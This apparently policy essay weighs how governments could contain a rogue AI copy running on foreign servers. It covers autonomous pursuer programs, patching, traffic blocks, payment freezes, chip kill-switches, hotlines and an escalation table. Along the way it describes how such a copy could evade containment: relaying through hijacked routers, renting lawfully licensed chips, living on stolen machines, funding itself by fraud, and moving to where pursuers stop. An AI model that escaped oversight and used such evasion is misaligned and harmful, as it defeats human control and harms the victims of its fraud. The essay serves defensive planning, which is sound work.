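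BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, protected the Internet from insecure devices by overwriting their storage, so that many no longer worked. Its anonymous author claimed to have disabled more than two million devices, but the only source for that figure is the author. Destroying a router keeps it out of botnets but also cuts off the Internet connection of the household that owns it. BrickerBot is probably the closest precedent for a pursuer that disables a whole machine to be sure of stopping what runs on it.

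### Bontchev's objections and his alternative

Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, had described many of these problems years earlier. His paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* collected the objections that members of an online forum raised against beneficial viruses. The paper dates from a 1994 conference, according to *Are There Good Viruses?*.

Several of the objections apply directly to autonomous pursuers. Once a program spreads by itself, its author can't predict which systems it will reach and so can't test it on all of them. An author who finds a mistake can't easily correct every copy. Criminals can add harmful code to a trusted program and use it to get into other systems. Antivirus software has trouble telling helpful self-spreading programs from harmful ones, and false alarms waste as much of users' time as real infections. Asking the owner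 for permission on the spot can also be dangerous. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that stops to display the request while a patient's life depends on the machine.

A program that spreads by itself can do damage even when the people running it mean well and have full permission. In 1982 two researchers at Xerox wrote a worm that moved between idle computers on their own network and used them for calculations. Copies left running overnight sometimes became corrupted and crashed machines across the network, and the researchers stopped the experiments.

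Bontchev also reports the objection that a non-replicating program could do the same job with less risk. The police operations against Retadup and Emotet support this objection, because a central server removed the malware, so nothing had to spread. The objection is weaker for rogue AI copies that take no instructions from a server.

Bontchev accepted self-spreading programs that do nothing unless an administrator invites them. In his proposed design, a company publishes a program together with a cryptographic key that identifies it. An administrator who wants the program posts a signed invitation that names the site and explains how to enter it. The program proves its identity before it installs itself, and the administrator can order it to stop at any time. Antivirus companies already used a simpler version, in which a company's server offered each computer an update at login and denied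 network access if the user refused.

This design would remove most of the legal difficulty of pursuit, because the owner invites the program in. It would not work against a host that wants to keep a rogue AI copy as a customer.

### Patches, blocked traffic, payments and chips

Defenders can deny copies new machines by patching their own, without touching anyone else's. But *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that critical infrastructure can remain unpatched for years, sometimes because it has to run without interruption or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Even well-run organisations can be too slow. Nextgov reports that in 2003 the US tax authority was still installing Microsoft's patch with automated tools when Welchia arrived. AI may help defenders patch faster, but Guan and colleagues' worm could also exploit newly published flaws. Patching also doesn't stop a copy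 from running on machines it rents.

Networks in cooperating countries can refuse traffic from the copy's host. This takes effect quickly, as the disconnection of McColo did, without anyone entering a foreign machine. The copy could get around the block through a relay in a third country, such as a hijacked home router. If carriers blocked a whole country to prevent this, they would cut off millions of uninvolved people, and that country's government might consider the block more hostile than deleting one program.

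Controls on payments are slower. Exchanges can freeze stolen cryptocurrency once investigators have traced it, and banks can refuse to deal with a sanctioned host. But a copy that runs on a stolen machine pays no rent, and one in a haven may find a local exchange that ignores foreign requests.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes stricter controls on AI chips. Sellers would need a licence that records who receives each chip, and inspectors would check that the chips were still with those recipients. With built-in software, a chip can estimate its location from the time that signals take to reach it from known places, accurately enough to identify the country. The software could also make the chip stop working unless its supplier regularly authorised it.

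If the chips in a haven worked this way, the supplier could stop a rogue AI copy by refusing to renew an authorisation, without anyone having to break in. But the strategy proposes these controls mainly to keep chips from smugglers and terrorists, and it concedes that the software would not be perfectly secure. A copy that rents its server would be using a chip with a lawful owner and a valid licence, so somebody would still have to identify it. Many existing GPUs lack such controls, and small models can run on gaming cards. Governments may also refuse to buy chips that a foreign supplier can switch off. If a supplier switched off a data centre's chips from abroad, the local government might call that an attack too, even if the sales contract allowed it.

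RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers have rapid and flexible containment measures ready. These would work best while the model is still on the developer's own machines.

### Hotlines and consent agreed in advance

A hotline would let one government warn another about a copy, or explain a takedown before anyone mistook it for sabotage. The players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted one to China in place beforehand because they doubted they could set it up during a crisis. The other side might not believe the message, though, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not help with a copy in a small country that neither controls. Even a call that gets through can achieve little. The REvil arrests followed President Biden's call to Vladimir Putin, but the case then shrank.

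Governments could go further and agree in advance on a tool for removing rogue AI copies, which each would run on its own territory. They would also agree on what counts as a rogue copy, what evidence is enough and what the tool may do. When a copy appeared, officials would send its technical details to every participating government, and each would start the search in its own networks. The closest precedent is the French offer to remove PlugX, which each country could accept or decline. A government agency or network operator could also issue Bontchev's signed invitations for the same purpose.

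Under such an arrangement, a member could let the tool act on thousands of machines without approving each one, but the tool would still never cross a border without permission. The argument for autonomous pursuit usually combines freedom from case-by-case approval with freedom to cross borders. The tool would be fast in the countries where copies can find the most machines, which is where speed matters most.

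There are serious objections to it, however:

- The states most likely to shelter a copy are the least likely to join.
- Members might suspect that a tool written in another country contained a back door. They could inspect its code, but small states may not have the experts to do so.
- A government could use the tool against software it disliked, such as a messaging program popular with dissidents. The case of Autistici/Inventati shows how quickly a power against dangerous services can close a service with thousands of lawful users.
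- One faulty update could damage machines in every member country at the same time.

Independent inspection and a separate decision by each member before the tool runs would reduce the last three risks but slow the response. The first risk would remain, but members could limit the harm they suffer from a haven by quickly removing new copies at home. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a related idea, "joint off-switches" for dangerous AI projects, but doesn't explain how rivals would agree to install them.

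### One copy on a rented server

Suppose a copy of an open-weight model rents a server in a country whose government has ignored all previous requests. The copy supports itself by defrauding foreign companies, and investigators have found its IP address. The table lists the possible responses, from mildest to most severe. The times are rough estimates based partly on earlier takedowns.

| Response | Time to take effect | Consent needed | Risk of escalation |
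|---|---|---|---|
| Complain to the host and the hardware's owner | Hours to weeks | The company's | Very low |
| Warn victims, patch likely targets and remove copies at home | Days to months | Owners or courts at home | Very low |
| Give the host country's government the evidence | Hours to months | None; the government decides whether to act | Low |
| Freeze the copy's payments | Days to weeks | That of exchanges and banks, or courts over them | Low |
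| Cut the host's foreign connections | Minutes, once a carrier agrees | The carrier's, or an order from a court over it | Moderate |
| Delete the copy remotely, with a person approving each step | Hours to weeks | The host country's, which is missing | High |
| Release an autonomous pursuer | Minutes to days | That of every country it enters | Very high |
| Destroy the data centre or its power supply | Minutes to days | The host country's, which is missing | Could start a war |

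Investigators could warn victims, complain to the host and trace payments on the same day. The hardware may belong to a legitimate company that would cut the copy off, as some of MaxiDed's suppliers did with abusive customers. Telling the government is risky, because officials might decide to keep the copy, or might let the host warn its customer, in which case the copy could be gone before anyone acted.

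Cutting the host's connections is the most forceful step that doesn't require accessing the country's machines. It would stop the fraud for as long as the copy found no other route out, and it can be reversed if investigators are wrong. The host's other customers would also lose their connections, so the carrier or a judge would need to see good evidence.

Remote deletion is a much bigger step, even if it changes only one server. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives an example of an escalation ladder for attacks on rival AI projects, in which deleting code is overt sabotage, one level below physical strikes on data centres. The host country might not believe that its rival had deleted a rogue AI copy and not part of a national project. The pursuing government would also need a legal justification, such as necessity, which ordinary fraud would not be grave enough to support.

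When there is only one copy to remove, there is no reason to leave the decision to software, because a person can approve the removal in minutes once the preparation is complete. If investigators fear that the copy will move, they can ask in advance for time-limited approval to delete it from any server in the same data centre. This makes the operation faster while confining it to that data centre.

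There would be a case for an autonomous pursuer only if the copy had multiplied on many machines in that country, was causing grave harm from there, and could not be contained by blocking traffic and cleaning machines elsewhere. The pursuer would have to tell rogue copies from lawful ones on networks that its makers had never been able to test. They could program it to stop at the border, or whenever it met a system it did not recognise, but Vermeer's doubt about hunter/killer AI applies here too, because a capable opponent could move to the places where the pursuer was programmed to stop.
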